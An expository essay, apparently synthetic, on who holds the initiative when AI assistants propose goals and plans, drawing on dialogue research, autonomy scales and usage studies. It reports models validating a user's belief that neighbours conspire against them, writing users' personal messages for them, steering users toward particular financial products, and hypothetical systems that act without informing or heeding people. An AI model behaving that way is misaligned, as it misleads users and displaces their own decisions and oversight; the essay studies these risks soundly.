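# Who holds the initiative when an AI model proposes plans to its user

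## What it means to hold the initiative

In the study of human–computer interaction, initiative is the lead that one party takes in a conversation or shared task. The party with the initiative introduces a goal, an option or a step, and the other party responds. In a mixed-initiative system, the person and the computer can each take the lead at different moments. Assistants that run on large language models fit this description well because they both answer questions and make suggestions the user didn't ask for.

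Suppose the manager of a small charity asks an AI model what to do about falling donations. The model offers three plans: email former donors, apply for grants, or hold a fundraising event. It recommends the emails and offers to send them. The manager says "go ahead", and the model sends them. The manager asked the question and gave permission, but the model supplied almost everything in between, including the idea of focusing on former donors.

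### The assumption that users bring the goals

Much of the practice of AI safety rests on a simpler picture, in which users originate goals and models execute them.

Rules against misuse often judge the user's request. If someone asks for help breaking into a computer network, the model's answer depends on what they asked for and why they might want it. This is sensible when the harmful idea comes from the user. But suppose a person writes that a former business partner cheated them, asks what they can do, and gets a list of options that includes reading the partner's email. The request was innocuous, so a rule about requests would not prevent that reply. Developers can also screen what the model writes, which would stop some replies of this kind. Screening for dangerous text does not establish whether the user or the model came up with the idea, however, which matters to anyone who must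 later say what the user set out to do.

The same picture underlies a common form of oversight, in which the model shows a plan and the user approves it. Oversight here means a person's real ability to understand, change, refuse or stop what a system does. A user who has already worked out roughly how to reach the goal approves the model's plan by comparing it with their own, but the charity manager had no plan of their own to compare.

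The assumption predates language models, and the people who made it had decent reasons. In the 1990s, the TRAINS project built a system that helped a user plan rail shipments. Traum (1997), in *Views on Mixed-Initiative Interaction*, describes how the project divided this work into goal specification, plan proposal and verification. The user led on the goal by default, "since only the user knows the goal", and the system led on verification because it had the information on travel times and obstacles. The rail setting didn't determine who should lead plan proposal, but the designers gave that to the user too. Saarland University's course page *Mixed initiative* divides the roles in much the same way. The system may point out that a goal needs to change, but it cannot make original suggestions about goals.

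Kaur, Lyu and Shah (2026) argue in *Position* that newer assistants, many of which offer help unprompted, mostly still assume that somebody has already specified a goal. They find this assumption in all three kinds of system they examine: systems that predict a user's next need, agents that pursue a task over many steps, and mixed-initiative systems. They object that people often seek help precisely because they cannot yet say what they need. The verdict of this position paper may be a little severe, since Kaur and colleagues give partial credit to mixed-initiative systems that help users put unspoken wishes into words. Still, if they are right, designers have kept assuming a ready-made goal while building systems that can supply one.

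### Goals, plans and approval

A goal is something that someone wants to bring about, such as donations back at last year's level. A plan is a series of steps for getting there. A proposal is a goal, option or plan that the model puts forward and the user has not specified. The option set is the alternatives the user sees when choosing. The charity manager saw three, so an option the model left out, such as cutting costs, was not in the set even if it was sensible. Approval is the user's consent to a proposal, and execution is carrying out the plan.

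Ferguson and Allen (2005), in *Mixed-Initiative Dialogue Systems for Collaborative Problem-Solving*, define proposing more exactly. A party that proposes something wants it and will commit to it if the other party does too. Acceptance then binds them both. In their design, goals can come from the user or the system, so even builders of planning assistants did not all assume that goals come only from the user.

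Ferguson and Allen's worked example shows how much interpretation it takes to say who proposed what. A user says, "I want to purchase an LCD projector for my class." The user could be reporting a wish, to which "OK" is an adequate reply, or announcing a plan to buy one alone, to which the system could reply "good luck." The user could also be proposing that the two of them buy a projector together. Ferguson and Allen have the system prefer this collaborative reading where possible, because it is an assistant. After accepting the proposal, the system asks what the budget is, and the user answers fifteen hundred dollars. The system therefore raised the subject of a budget, but the user set the figure. In the charity's case, the model both raised the question of whom to contact and answered it.

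How much the model can fill in depends on what the user brings. If the manager had brought both a goal and a plan, the instruction would have been something like "Email everyone who gave last year and has not given since, use this text, and send it on Tuesday." The model would carry this out, and the assumption would hold. A manager who brings only a goal wants donations to recover by spring and asks how to achieve that. A manager who brings neither might ask what the charity should work on, or might ask nothing and receive a suggestion from a proactive assistant, which offers help or plans without being asked.

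The running example falls between the last two. "Falling donations" is more a complaint than a goal. The manager may have wanted more money, an explanation, or a way to manage on less. By recommending emails to lapsed donors, the model also narrowed the aim to winning them back, and the manager's "go ahead" approved that aim along with the plan.

*Mixed-Initiative Human-Robot Interaction* (Jiang and Arkin, 2015) describes who holds the initiative by dividing a mission into goal setting, planning and execution, listing which of these the human and the robot may each control, and counting the overlap. If the human controls goal setting and planning and the robot controls execution, the overlap is zero and the paper calls the team "disjoint". At the other extreme, the human and the robot share all three.

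Their scheme has a condition that matters a good deal here. An initiative counts as mixed only if each party has the authority to seize it from the other. By that test the charity's assistant is hardly mixed at all, since the manager can overrule the model at any point and the model cannot overrule the manager. Jiang and Arkin complain that many supposedly mixed-initiative robots are one-sided in just this way. Yet in the charity's case the party with all the authority contributed the least content. Authority and origination come apart, and a description that records only who could have said no will miss where the plan came from. (How much a computer does on its own is a further matter, for which engineers have a well-known ten-level scale.)

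### From a geography tutor to "mixed initiative"

Jiang and Arkin trace the earliest known use of the term "mixed initiative" to *AI in CAI* (Carbonell, 1970), a paper on computer-assisted instruction. Jaime Carbonell, at the firm Bolt Beranek and Newman, wrote a set of programs called SCHOLAR that could hold a tutorial dialogue on the geography of South America, among other subjects. The initiative was mixed because the student and the computer could both ask and answer questions. The purpose of the lesson was clear throughout, while control of the conversation passed between them.

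Traum later compared initiative to tempo in chess or *sente* in go. Players take turns by rule, but a player has the initiative only when free to use the turn for their own ends, and loses it when the opponent's last move forces a reply. Other writers came to the idea through a 1990s dispute over whether software agents should do work for people or good graphical interfaces should leave people in control. In *Mixed-Initiative Interaction*, James Allen, Eric Horvitz and colleagues present mixed initiative as a way to resolve this dispute, with person and computer each contributing what they do best when it is most useful. Allen supplied a taxonomy of mixed-initiative dialogue, and Horvitz wrote about uncertainty, the problem that motivated his rule for when an assistant should step in.

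*Mixed-Initiative Interaction = Mixed Computation* (Ramakrishnan, Capra and Pérez-Quiñones, 2002) describes three of the levels of mixed initiative, using a telephone pizza service as an example. The most basic is unsolicited reporting. The system asks what size of pizza the caller would like, the caller says "sausage", and the system notes the topping and asks about the size again. The subdialogue is a level above this, and in it one party interrupts to clear something up, such as when the system has not understood. At the most sophisticated level, the parties negotiate over who should lead, like a couple who both have news and discuss who should tell it first.

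These grades have little to do with which pizzas the caller can order. Ramakrishnan and colleagues count 24 ways the call can go, depending on what the caller mentions and when, and all but one are mixed-initiative. All 24 end with a size, a topping and a crust, which the caller chooses from the shop's menu however often they take the initiative.

### Leading the talk and leading the task

*Tracking Initiative in Collaborative Dialogue Interactions*, by Chu-Carroll and Brown of Bell Laboratories, draws the missing distinction most clearly. In its example, a student tells an adviser that they want to take a natural language processing course to meet a seminar requirement, and asks who teaches it. The adviser could name the teacher, which leaves the student in the lead. Or the adviser could say that the student can't take the course because they haven't taken a prerequisite, which takes over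 the conversation but doesn't suggest an alternative. In a fuller answer, the adviser also suggests that the student take distributed programming to meet the requirement and sit in on the natural language processing course.

Earlier models of dialogue could not distinguish the last two answers, because the adviser takes the conversational lead in both. Chu-Carroll and Brown therefore separate dialogue initiative, the lead on what the parties talk about next, from task initiative, the lead on what they are to do. A speaker has the task initiative when they directly propose actions, including ways to approach the problem, such as tackling one part first.

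Suppose the charity manager asks what to do about donations, then which plan is best, then what the email would contain, and finally whether the model could send it. Although the manager has asked every question, the model has led the task throughout, because every action under discussion came from the model's replies.

Now suppose the manager starts by telling the model to email everyone who gave last year and has not given since. The model asks which date to count from and who should sign. Although the model asks all the questions this time, the manager still holds the task initiative. If the model then asked whether to leave out people who had complained, it would be making a small proposal, and the task initiative would begin to shift.

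On a strict reading of Chu-Carroll and Brown's definitions, a party that proposes an action takes the dialogue initiative as well as the task initiative, because a proposal also seeks the other party's agreement. The model therefore holds both when it proposes plans. The manager keeps the dialogue initiative only when asking questions of fact, such as how many lapsed donors there are. The manager's opening question, "What should I do?", hands over both kinds of initiative. It resembles "Any suggestions?", which Chu-Carroll and Brown give as an example of an explicit handover of both.

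In 1,042 turns of dialogue from the TRAINS project, the participant in the role of the system held the dialogue initiative in about 30% of turns and the task initiative in only 4%, which is roughly what the old assumption predicts. The assumption fits airline reservation calls less well. There, the travel agent held the task initiative in 58% of turns, although the customer was presumably the one who wanted to travel. A person can also lead a conversation without deciding what gets done. In dialogues where one person gave instructions and another followed them, the instructor held the task initiative in all 320 turns, while the follower held the dialogue initiative in 43 of them.

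*Mixed Initiative in Dialogue* (Walker and Whittaker, 1990) sorts utterances into assertions, commands, questions and prompts, and uses the type to decide who controls a stretch of talk. Someone who asks a question or issues a command generally controls it. Walker and Whittaker count "My suggestion would be that you do…" as a command, so a model's recommendation would put the model in control. A prompt, such as "yeah" or "okay", passes control to the listener. In one of their transcripts, a speaker interrupts an account of someone's finances to ask for a figure, gets it, and says "go ahead", which they code as a prompt that hands control back.

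That coding makes the manager's approval an abdication. But the approval could also count as a command, which is an utterance intended to instigate action, because it caused emails to be sent rather than just letting someone carry on talking. That would put the manager in control. Both readings seem fair, and they differ on who was in charge at the moment of approval, but neither makes the manager the source of the plan.

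Trained readers don't always agree on who holds the initiative either. When Chu-Carroll and Brown had two more people label about a tenth of the TRAINS dialogues, agreement on the kappa scale (where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect) was 0.69 for dialogue initiative and 0.57 for task initiative. By the usual standard, the first figure is high enough to support tentative conclusions and the second is not. Chu-Carroll and Brown partly blame kappa itself, which is unreliable when one answer is as common as "the manager" was in those transcripts. That is reasonable, and more evenly balanced dialogues might well have produced a higher figure. But the coders had a written definition and only two parties to choose between, and they still agreed less about who was leading the task than about who was leading the dialogue.

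## How to trace who contributed each part of a plan

Chu-Carroll and Brown's coders recorded who led the task and who led the dialogue in each turn of a conversation. But a finished plan usually mixes material from both parties, so anyone judging who decided what will also want to know who contributed each part. The practical way to find out is to split the plan into parts and look for each one in the transcript.

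### Seven parts of a plan

A plan has up to seven parts: the goal, the measure of success, the options, the choice among them, the steps, the timing and the execution. For each part, the coder starts from what happened and works back to the first message that contains it, then notes who wrote the message and copies out the words. Coders who read from the beginning are tempted to credit early ideas that nobody took up. The coder then reads forward from that first message to see whether the other party changed the part before anyone acted on it.

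Suppose that in the charity example, when the model recommended emailing former donors, it also said that the campaign would be a success if one in ten of them gave again, and that Thursday morning was the best time to send. The manager said "go ahead", as before.

| Part | In the charity's exchange | Who introduced it | What the other party changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Stop the fall in donations | Manager | The model narrowed it to winning back former donors |
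| Measure of success | One in ten gives again | Model | Nothing |
| Options | Emails, grants or an event | Model | Nothing |
| Choice | The emails | Manager, on the model's recommendation | Nothing |
| Steps | List former donors, write the text, send it | Model | Nothing |
| Timing | Thursday morning | Model | Nothing |
| Execution | Sending the emails | Model | Nothing |

The manager supplied two parts, the goal and the choice, and the model supplied five.

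Coders could disagree about both parts credited to the manager, the choice and the goal. The table credits a choice to whoever settles it, but the model picked out the emails first, so a coder who goes strictly by first mention would credit the model with the choice. A coder who reads "falling donations" as a complaint rather than a goal would credit the model with the goal too. If a coder does both, the manager is left with contributing a problem and permission, but no part of the plan.

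*Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (2026) describes a method for reporting what people and AI models each did in a piece of research. The report must state its coding rule and give both counts for borderline items. For the charity, that means reporting two parts against five if the choice belongs to whoever settled it, and one against six if it belongs to whoever first recommended it. The method also marks inflection points, where a person's decision or a small decision by the model changes the direction of the work, and attaches the decisive quotation to each. The charity's inflection point is the recommendation, which changed the subject from donations in general to people who had stopped giving.

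If nobody contributed a part of the plan, such as a measure of success, the coder should write "nobody" rather than credit the model by default. A part can also come from outside the visible conversation, such as from developer instructions that the user never saw.

### Why a count is not a weight

A count of five to two doesn't establish that the model did most of the deciding. Changing the goal would have changed everything else in the plan, whereas moving the emails to Friday would have changed very little. The count also depends on how finely the coder divides the plan. If the coder splits the steps into four parts (finding the donors, writing the text, choosing who signs it and preparing the send), the model's count rises from five to eight, though nobody has decided anything more.

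*I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions* (Kim, Mindel and colleagues, 2026) describes CoTrace, a more elaborate system that scores each contribution, using language models to read the transcript. CoTrace breaks each goal into requirements, the smallest conditions that a reader could check with a yes or no, such as "include a rest stop after lunch" in a plan for a day in Manhattan. It then splits every message into single actions, labels each action as shaping the goal, carrying it out or neither, and scores its influence on each requirement. An action scores 4 or 5 if it directly creates or changes the requirement, 1 to 3 if it only prompts it, and 0 if it is unrelated. A party's contribution to a requirement is the sum of its actions' scores for that requirement.

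The low scores record indirect influence, which the seven-part table misses. Suppose the model shows the manager a draft email and the manager, on reading it, asks for a line about the charity's new minibus. The manager introduced the line, but might never have thought of it without the draft. CoTrace could give the manager 5 and the model 2. Kim and colleagues sorted a small sample by hand and found that in 60% of the cases where a model had indirectly influenced a user's requirement, the user, like the manager, was reacting to something the model had produced.

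These scores still measure influence, not importance. The rest stop counts as one requirement, the same as a decision to spend the day in Brooklyn instead.

Kim and colleagues ran CoTrace on 638 conversations from five chat platforms, covering programming, data analysis, writing and planning. Users accounted for 75–89% of the goal-shaping and models for 96–99% of the execution, but the models' share of the goal-shaping grew as the goals became more specific. Models created 33% of the individual requirements in academic writing, 38% in planning and 47% in data analysis. These percentages count only who created each requirement, so they measure something different from the goal-shaping shares in much the same conversations, and neither set is the single correct measure.

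Programmers seem to divide the work with models in a similar way. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions with the company's coding assistant, Claude Code. In a typical session, people decided most of what to do and Claude decided most of how to do it.

In logs of people working with autonomous agents, which can act without first sending a message, the agents contributed only 5–18% of the requirements CoTrace counted. Kim and colleagues conclude that these agents show less goal-shaping initiative than chat models. This may understate the agents' initiative, because CoTrace counts only requirements that somebody states in the dialogue. If an agent books a hotel by the station without comment, its choice of location isn't counted. When Kim and colleagues made agents send a message before each action in a simulation, the agents' share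 of requirements rose from 24.5% to 42.9%. The increase could mean that the agents decided more or only that they disclosed more of their decisions. A coder tracing an agent's plan therefore needs the record of its actions as well as its messages.

The transcript is a better guide to what users contributed than their own accounts. Kim and colleagues had ten people plan trips with a model and then look at CoTrace's analysis of their conversations. Nine said the analysis had helped them notice something they had missed, and one said, "I didn't necessarily make the micro decisions". On average, participants lowered their rating of their share of the execution by 1.8 points on a five-point scale. However, this was a small group of frequent AI users, who may simply have adjusted their ratings towards the scores they were shown.

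Even with better evidence of who contributed what, people can disagree about what to do. Two graduate students acting as teaching assistants used the tool to review the same student's conversations with a model, and one gave the student's work a score of 0 while the other left it at 100.

### Checking one coder against another

Because so much rests on judgment, two people should code the same transcripts separately and compare results. Suppose they code six plans, two of which set no dates, so that there are 40 parts in all, and they agree on 34. That is 85%, but two people guessing would also agree quite often. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

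κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If each coder credits the user with half the parts and the model with the other half, chance agreement is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5. With observed agreement of 0.85, kappa is (0.85 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.70. Chu-Carroll and Brown use thresholds from Carletta, who suggested that a kappa above 0.8 is good and that one between 0.67 and 0.8 allows tentative conclusions. The agreement between these two coders therefore allows tentative conclusions, and they would have needed to agree on at least 37 parts for kappa to exceed 0.8.

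With the same 34 agreements, kappa drops to 0.17 if both coders credit the model with 36 of the 40 parts, because chance agreement is then 0.82. Chu-Carroll and Brown had a milder version of this problem, and it will be common with models that write nearly the whole plan. The coders should therefore publish the full breakdown of their answers alongside kappa.

The coders should also look at the six disagreements one by one. If five of them concern the choice, the rule about recommendations is probably unclear, and they should rewrite it and test it on transcripts they have not yet seen.

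Researchers now often give this work to language models, which makes the exact wording of the rule even more important. *Collaborative Gym* (2024), a framework for studying how people and AI agents work together, includes a prompt for judging initiative that closely follows Chu-Carroll and Brown. It defines taking the task initiative as proposing actions "that other members should perform". On a strict reading, an assistant that writes "I could send these emails for you" has not taken the task initiative, because it is proposing an action for itself, although it plainly has in the ordinary sense. The prompt also asks for a single yes or no answer covering both task and dialogue initiative, so the answers cannot distinguish between them.

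### How often people ask for direction

Large collections of conversations give some idea of how often users leave room for a model to make proposals. A 2025 OpenAI study by Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues sorted messages to ChatGPT by what the user wanted. Roughly half were "asking", where the user wanted information or clarification. About 40% were "doing", where the user wanted an output or a completed task. The rest were "expressing", where the user wanted neither.

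Newer data from OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) show that people are more than twice as likely to use ChatGPT for "doing" at work as outside it, while "asking" is still the largest category outside work. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), which applies the same categories to conversations from India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, found that asking's share had gradually fallen, while doing's share stayed roughly stable except in Nigeria, where it rose. The worldwide figures probably understate how much people instruct these systems, because OpenAI's *Signals individual data*, which runs to September 2026, leaves out enterprise accounts and the coding tool Codex.

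Classifying a message as asking or doing doesn't show whether the model or the user made the plan. A question about the capital of Peru counts as asking, but so does "What should I do about falling donations?", which invites the model to propose a plan. An instruction to write an appeal to donors counts as doing, although it leaves nearly everything in the appeal to the model. Kim and colleagues tested vague instructions in simulations where language models played both user and assistant. When the simulated user could give only loose directions, the assistant's share of the requirements rose from 31% to 70%. Real users might behave differently, but the size of the change suggests that how much the user specifies matters more than whether the user asks a question or gives an instruction.

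Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) gives a narrower measure, the share of conversations in which people ask what they should do in their own lives. Anthropic sampled 1 million conversations from March and April 2026 and filtered for unique users, which left about 639,000. About 38,000 of these, or 6%, asked for such guidance, and three-quarters of those concerned health, careers, relationships or money. The charity manager's question would not have been counted because it was about the charity, so requests for direction of every kind would make up more than 6%.

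Sorting requests also leaves out what models add to their answers. Tim de Silva of Stanford and colleagues at MIT had 1,000 people write prompts asking for financial advice, then used the prompts to test ChatGPT 5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash. *What AI Tells People Seeking Low-Cost Financial Advice* (Blumberg, 2026) reports that 83% of the answers discussed liquidity, meaning how easily people could get at their money, although only 6% of users had brought it up. That was probably good advice. The models also often recommended particular products, such as Vanguard or Fidelity index funds, to people who hadn't asked for one. In a seven-part table, the fund's name would be a detail within the steps, but it determines which company gets the money. De Silva points out that the models' developers could have an incentive to steer that choice.

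### When the model supplies the words

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study of people handing decisions to a model. It covers 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025 and examines three kinds of distortion. Reality distortion affects what a person believes, as when the model agrees with a user that their neighbors are conspiring against them. Value judgment distortion affects what a person thinks is right or important, and can arise when a user relies on the model to say whether their partner is a bad person. Action distortion affects what a person does, and can arise when a user has the model make personal decisions or write the messages that carry them out.

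A small model screened out irrelevant conversations, and a larger one rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe for each kind. On a test set, more than 95% of the larger model's ratings fell within one level of a human's. That is a fairly forgiving test, because two people picking among four levels at random would be within one level of each other 62.5% of the time.

Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, reality distortion, occurred in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300, and each of the other two occurred in more than one in 10,000. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle were moderate or severe for at least one kind, compared with less than 1% in software development. Sharma and colleagues estimate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential for reality distortion.

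Their account of action distortion bears most directly on who contributed what. In one group of conversations, users repeatedly asked what to say to a romantic interest. Claude wrote complete messages, including emojis, and gave instructions such as to wait three or four hours before replying. The users appeared to send these messages word for word or nearly so, then came back for the next one. In the seven-part table, the user contributes the goal and the execution, and the model contributes most of the rest. This is almost the same as the charity's case, except that here the person does the sending. Someone who saw only the messages the other person received would attribute all of it to the user.

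Sharma and colleagues found signs that action distortion had actually occurred in about 0.018% of all conversations. For example, some users sent a message Claude had drafted, regretted it, and wrote things like "it wasn't me" or "I should have listened to my own intuition". The researchers found signs of actual reality distortion in 0.048% of conversations, and most of those users kept the beliefs they had formed. They found no such signs for value judgments, but people rarely return to a chat to report that they've been judging others by someone else's standards.

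In a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for any of the three distortions received a higher proportion of thumbs-up than average. The pattern reversed for action distortion once there were signs that it had happened, presumably because the user had by then seen the result. Approval given straight after a proposal is therefore weak evidence that the proposal suited the person. The proportion of troubling conversations in the rated set rose between late 2024 and late 2025, but Sharma and colleagues can't say whether this was due to changes in the models, the users, or the kind of user who leaves ratings.

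The researchers mostly rated a conversation's potential to distort someone's beliefs, values or actions, because they could not see the person's values or what happened next. They looked at single conversations from one company's product, so a user who had thought a decision through elsewhere might look like one who had left it to the AI. They also excluded users who showed malicious intent, and transcripts of criminal use raise separate problems.

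### What the user wanted beforehand

A transcript may not show what the user had already thought of before typing. If the charity manager had been thinking about former donors for weeks, the model only put into words what the manager had half decided. The transcript could be identical if the manager had never considered them. Anthropic noted in its study of personal guidance that it could not tell from transcripts whether Claude had changed anyone's mind.

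Following people after the conversation fills part of the gap. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, in which 2,302 people in Britain talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a health, career or relationship problem with one of eight versions of the model, which differed in how they gave advice. The rest, a control group, discussed their hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the model's advice, compared with 59.5% of the control group.

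People did not become much more cautious when more was at stake. Even among those with the most severe problems, 62% reported following the advice. Giving the model personal details about the user slightly raised the overall share who reported following the advice, from 73.6% to 77.7%. But those who had discussed a problem were no better off at follow-up than those who had talked about hobbies.

The trial doesn't show that the model decided what three-quarters of these people did. People reported their own behavior, and someone who already meant to see a doctor would truthfully say they had followed advice to see one. Participants were more likely to follow advice they found surprising, which is some evidence that the model did more than repeat their existing plans, but this is only a correlation. Luettgau and colleagues randomized the kind of conversation people had, whereas randomized tests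 of suggestions vary whether people see a particular suggestion.

### Asking for direction is a decision too

Someone who asks a model what to do has already decided whom to ask. The charity manager could have asked a colleague or the trustees instead. The manager had the initiative and handed it over by asking. In the conversations that Sharma and colleagues flagged for value judgments, users nearly always sought the model's verdict themselves. Sharma and colleagues accept a good deal of this argument. They say that deferring to someone is not in itself disempowering and that treating a doctor as an authority is often appropriate. Their concern is whether the person ends up with false beliefs or acts against their own values.

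The argument is correct but incomplete. A coder should record the request as the user's contribution, but asking for advice shows only that the user chose an adviser, not that they chose the advice. A user may ask "what do I say now?" 50 times without ever deciding what to say.

How much a request covers depends on its wording. A user who writes "What should I do about falling donations?" is asking for options and probably a recommendation, but is less clearly asking the model to decide what counts as success. "Work out what to do and get on with it" would cover every part of the plan, including the choice of Thursday morning. The coder can add a row to the table that quotes the request exactly, then mark each part the model supplied as inside or outside the request.

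Models sometimes make proposals that nobody requested. In the British trial, the model that talked about hobbies had no instructions except to keep to the subject, and nobody in that group had come with a problem to solve. The model still gave about 0.4 pieces of advice per exchange.

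## How to rate a system's autonomy, and what approval leaves to the proposer

Coders can trace a plan only after somebody has made it, but a company deciding whether to deploy an assistant wants to know in advance how much the system will do on its own. Engineers have rated automation for this purpose since the 1970s, and researchers have recently built similar scales for AI agents. Nearly all of these scales measure how far a machine can go before a person has to step in, not how much of the plan comes from the machine.

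### The ten levels

In a 1951 article on improving air traffic control, the psychologist Paul Fitts listed what people do better and what machines do better. Sheridan, in *Automation as alien*, calls the list well out of date, because sensors and computers have since overtaken people at many of the things Fitts said people did better. The list also encouraged engineers to assign each job entirely to people or entirely to machines.

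*Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) reviewed how people control underwater vehicles and robot arms from a distance, and set out a ten-level scale that allowed for arrangements in between. The table paraphrases the condensed version in *Man versus Machine or Man + Machine?* (Cummings, 2014) and adds what each level would look like at the charity.

| Level | What the computer does | At the charity |
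|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | The manager thinks of the emails, writes them and sends them |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of alternatives | The model lists every possible response to falling donations |
| 3 | Narrows the alternatives to a few | The model offers emails, grants or an event |
| 4 | Suggests one | The model recommends the emails |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | The model sends the emails after "go ahead" |
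| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | The model sends them at noon unless the manager objects |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | The model sends them and reports back |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked | The manager has to ask what went out |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it decides to | The manager may never hear about the emails |
| 10 | Decides everything and ignores the person | The model runs the appeals whatever the manager wants |

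The charity's exchange reached level 5 because the model sent the emails once the manager approved. If the manager had copied the text and sent the emails manually, the same advice would have rated level 4.

Levels 2 to 4 are near the human end of the scale because the person still decides and acts. But by level 3 the computer has chosen which options the person sees, and at the charity those options didn't include cutting costs. Level 2 avoids this problem by requiring a complete set of alternatives. A computer steering an underwater arm may have few enough moves to list them all, but nobody can list every response to falling donations. A model that answers an open question like the manager's is therefore at level 3 or higher, and its rating doesn't depend on what it leaves out.

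The rating also doesn't depend on who raised the subject. In a revised wording on PetroWiki, a reference site for petroleum engineers, level 2 begins with the person asking the computer to suggest options. In the condensed version, the computer offers them whether or not anyone asked. If the charity's assistant had noticed the fall in donations itself and proposed the emails before the manager said anything, that would also be level 5 with the manager's approval. Leaving out who raised the subject did little harm underwater, where an operator who sends an arm down to take a nut off a bolt knows what the job is before the computer does anything.

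Cummings describes the scale as mainly about who has the authority to make the final decision, and much less about how the person and computer collaborate. The scale's rating is correct about authority here, since the charity manager had that authority.

### Four functions instead of one number

A single autonomy rating lumps together different kinds of work. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) splits the work into four functions: acquiring information, analyzing it, selecting a decision, and carrying it out. Designers can automate each function to a different degree, from fully manual to fully automatic.

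| Function | What happened at the charity | Automation |
|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | The manager reported the fall in donations, and the model looked up nothing before replying | Low |
| Analyzing information | The model worked out what might help | High |
| Selecting a decision | The model recommended the emails and the manager agreed | Medium |
| Carrying it out | The model listed the former donors, wrote the emails and sent them | High |

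The low rating in the top row is not reassuring, because it means the model recommended writing to former donors without checking whether the charity had lost any. Perhaps the same people were still giving, but less.

This profile is more informative than a single rating of 5 because it shows that the manager only reported the problem and agreed to a solution. However, it has no separate row for generating the options, which a coder could count as analysis or as part of the selection. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* treats this as a separate function, alongside monitoring displays, selecting an option and implementing it. At the charity, the manager monitored, the model generated every option, they selected one together, and the model implemented it. Most ratings don't record who generated the options, which is the information needed to tell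 where a plan came from.

### What critics say about levels

Sheridan commented in 2000 that people had taken the scale's levels "more seriously than were expected" (quoted in Shneiderman, 2020, *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*). Cummings agrees that nobody intended them as rigid design criteria, and thinks they gave engineers a way to picture the range of possible designs and a language for arguing about them. This is a fair reply to the complaint that the scale doesn't tell designers what to build.

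It is a weaker reply to Matthew Johnson and Jeffrey Bradshaw, who study how people and robots work together and think the levels misdescribe that work. The levels divide a task between the person and the machine, but in joint activity each party's work depends on what the other is doing. The model's recommendation depended on how the manager described the problem, and the manager's approval depended on how the model described the emails. Moving the job of sending from the model to the manager would change the level but not this dependence.

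Shneiderman objects that a single line from human control to automation forces a choice between them, and proposes a chart with a separate dimension for each. An airbag has high automation and no human control, because nobody has time to intervene. Playing the piano is the reverse. Shneiderman wants most designs to be high on both, and points to cameras and elevators, which do a great deal automatically while their users still see themselves as operating them. On this view, an assistant could write and send hundreds of emails while the manager decided who should get them and why.

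The chart is less helpful for the charity as it actually was. Automation was high. The manager's control was also high if control means being able to stop or change the plan, but low if it means having shaped the plan.

These critics don't agree on what should replace the levels. Johnson and colleagues see machines as partners in an activity, while Shneiderman insists that computers "are not teammates, collaborators, or co-active partners". Jamieson and Skraaning describe the levels as "abstractions suffering a crisis of confidence". They doubt that the levels predict much, and would stop using them to guide design.

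### Scales for AI agents

Researchers who write about AI agents still use levels of autonomy. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five, each named after the user's role. It illustrates all five with the same request for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022.

| Level | User's role | How the agent handles the request |
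|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans the research, while the agent suggests searches and summarizes reports |
| 2 | Collaborator | The agent drafts a plan, the user edits it directly, and they divide the work |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent plans and does the research, and asks the user for preferences and advice |
| 4 | Approver | The agent displays its plan without asking for comments, and stops only for things like passwords and sign-off |
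| 5 | Observer | The agent does everything, and the user can only watch or switch it off |

The user sets the goal at every level, because the user's request is the same at each one. Feng and colleagues define a user as whoever "issues an initial request for the agent's services". An agent that asks follow-up questions is proactive, but that doesn't make it the user. By this definition, an assistant that brings up falling donations unprompted has no user until someone asks it for something.

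The charity's assistant is hard to place on this scale. It acted only with approval, which fits level 1, where an agent may suggest actions but not take them on its own. But a level 1 agent is supposed to leave long-term planning to the user, and this one did the planning, as a level 3 agent would. After the opening question, the manager only signed off, as a user would at level 4.

The difference between levels 3 and 4 is more useful here than the level number itself. Before writing the report, a level 3 agent may ask what the user wants from it. A level 4 agent picks a casual, bullet-pointed format and asks the user to confirm it, offering other formats only if the user refuses. Both consult the user, but the level 4 agent's choice stands unless the user objects.

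Feng and colleagues also propose a way to measure an agent's level. The evaluator gives the agent a set of tasks with no help from a user. If the agent falls short of a chosen success rate, the evaluator tries again with a user who can only approve or refuse, then with one who also gives advice, and so on until it passes. The charity's assistant would probably rate level 4, because it needed only approval. The test measures the least help an agent needs to succeed at tasks the evaluator has chosen, so it would not detect an agent that proposes tasks of its own.

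*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for organizations that build their own agents, adopts these five levels and calls for stricter controls at the higher ones. Two companies could therefore apply quite different controls to the charity's assistant if one based its rating on the assistant waiting for approval and the other on the planning it does. An approval step should also give little reassurance, because, as Feng and colleagues point out, an agent that can earn money entirely alone poses similar risks to one that can do so once a user clicks to approve.

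Other scales come closer to recording who sets the goal. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) compares Feng and colleagues' levels with an earlier scale by Morris and colleagues, in which the AI progresses from a consultant to a collaborator. The consultant plays a substantive role only when a person calls on it, so the scale records whether an assistant waits for a request. The collaborator engages in "interactive coordination of goals & tasks", which allows that goals may be open to discussion but doesn't specify who suggested them.

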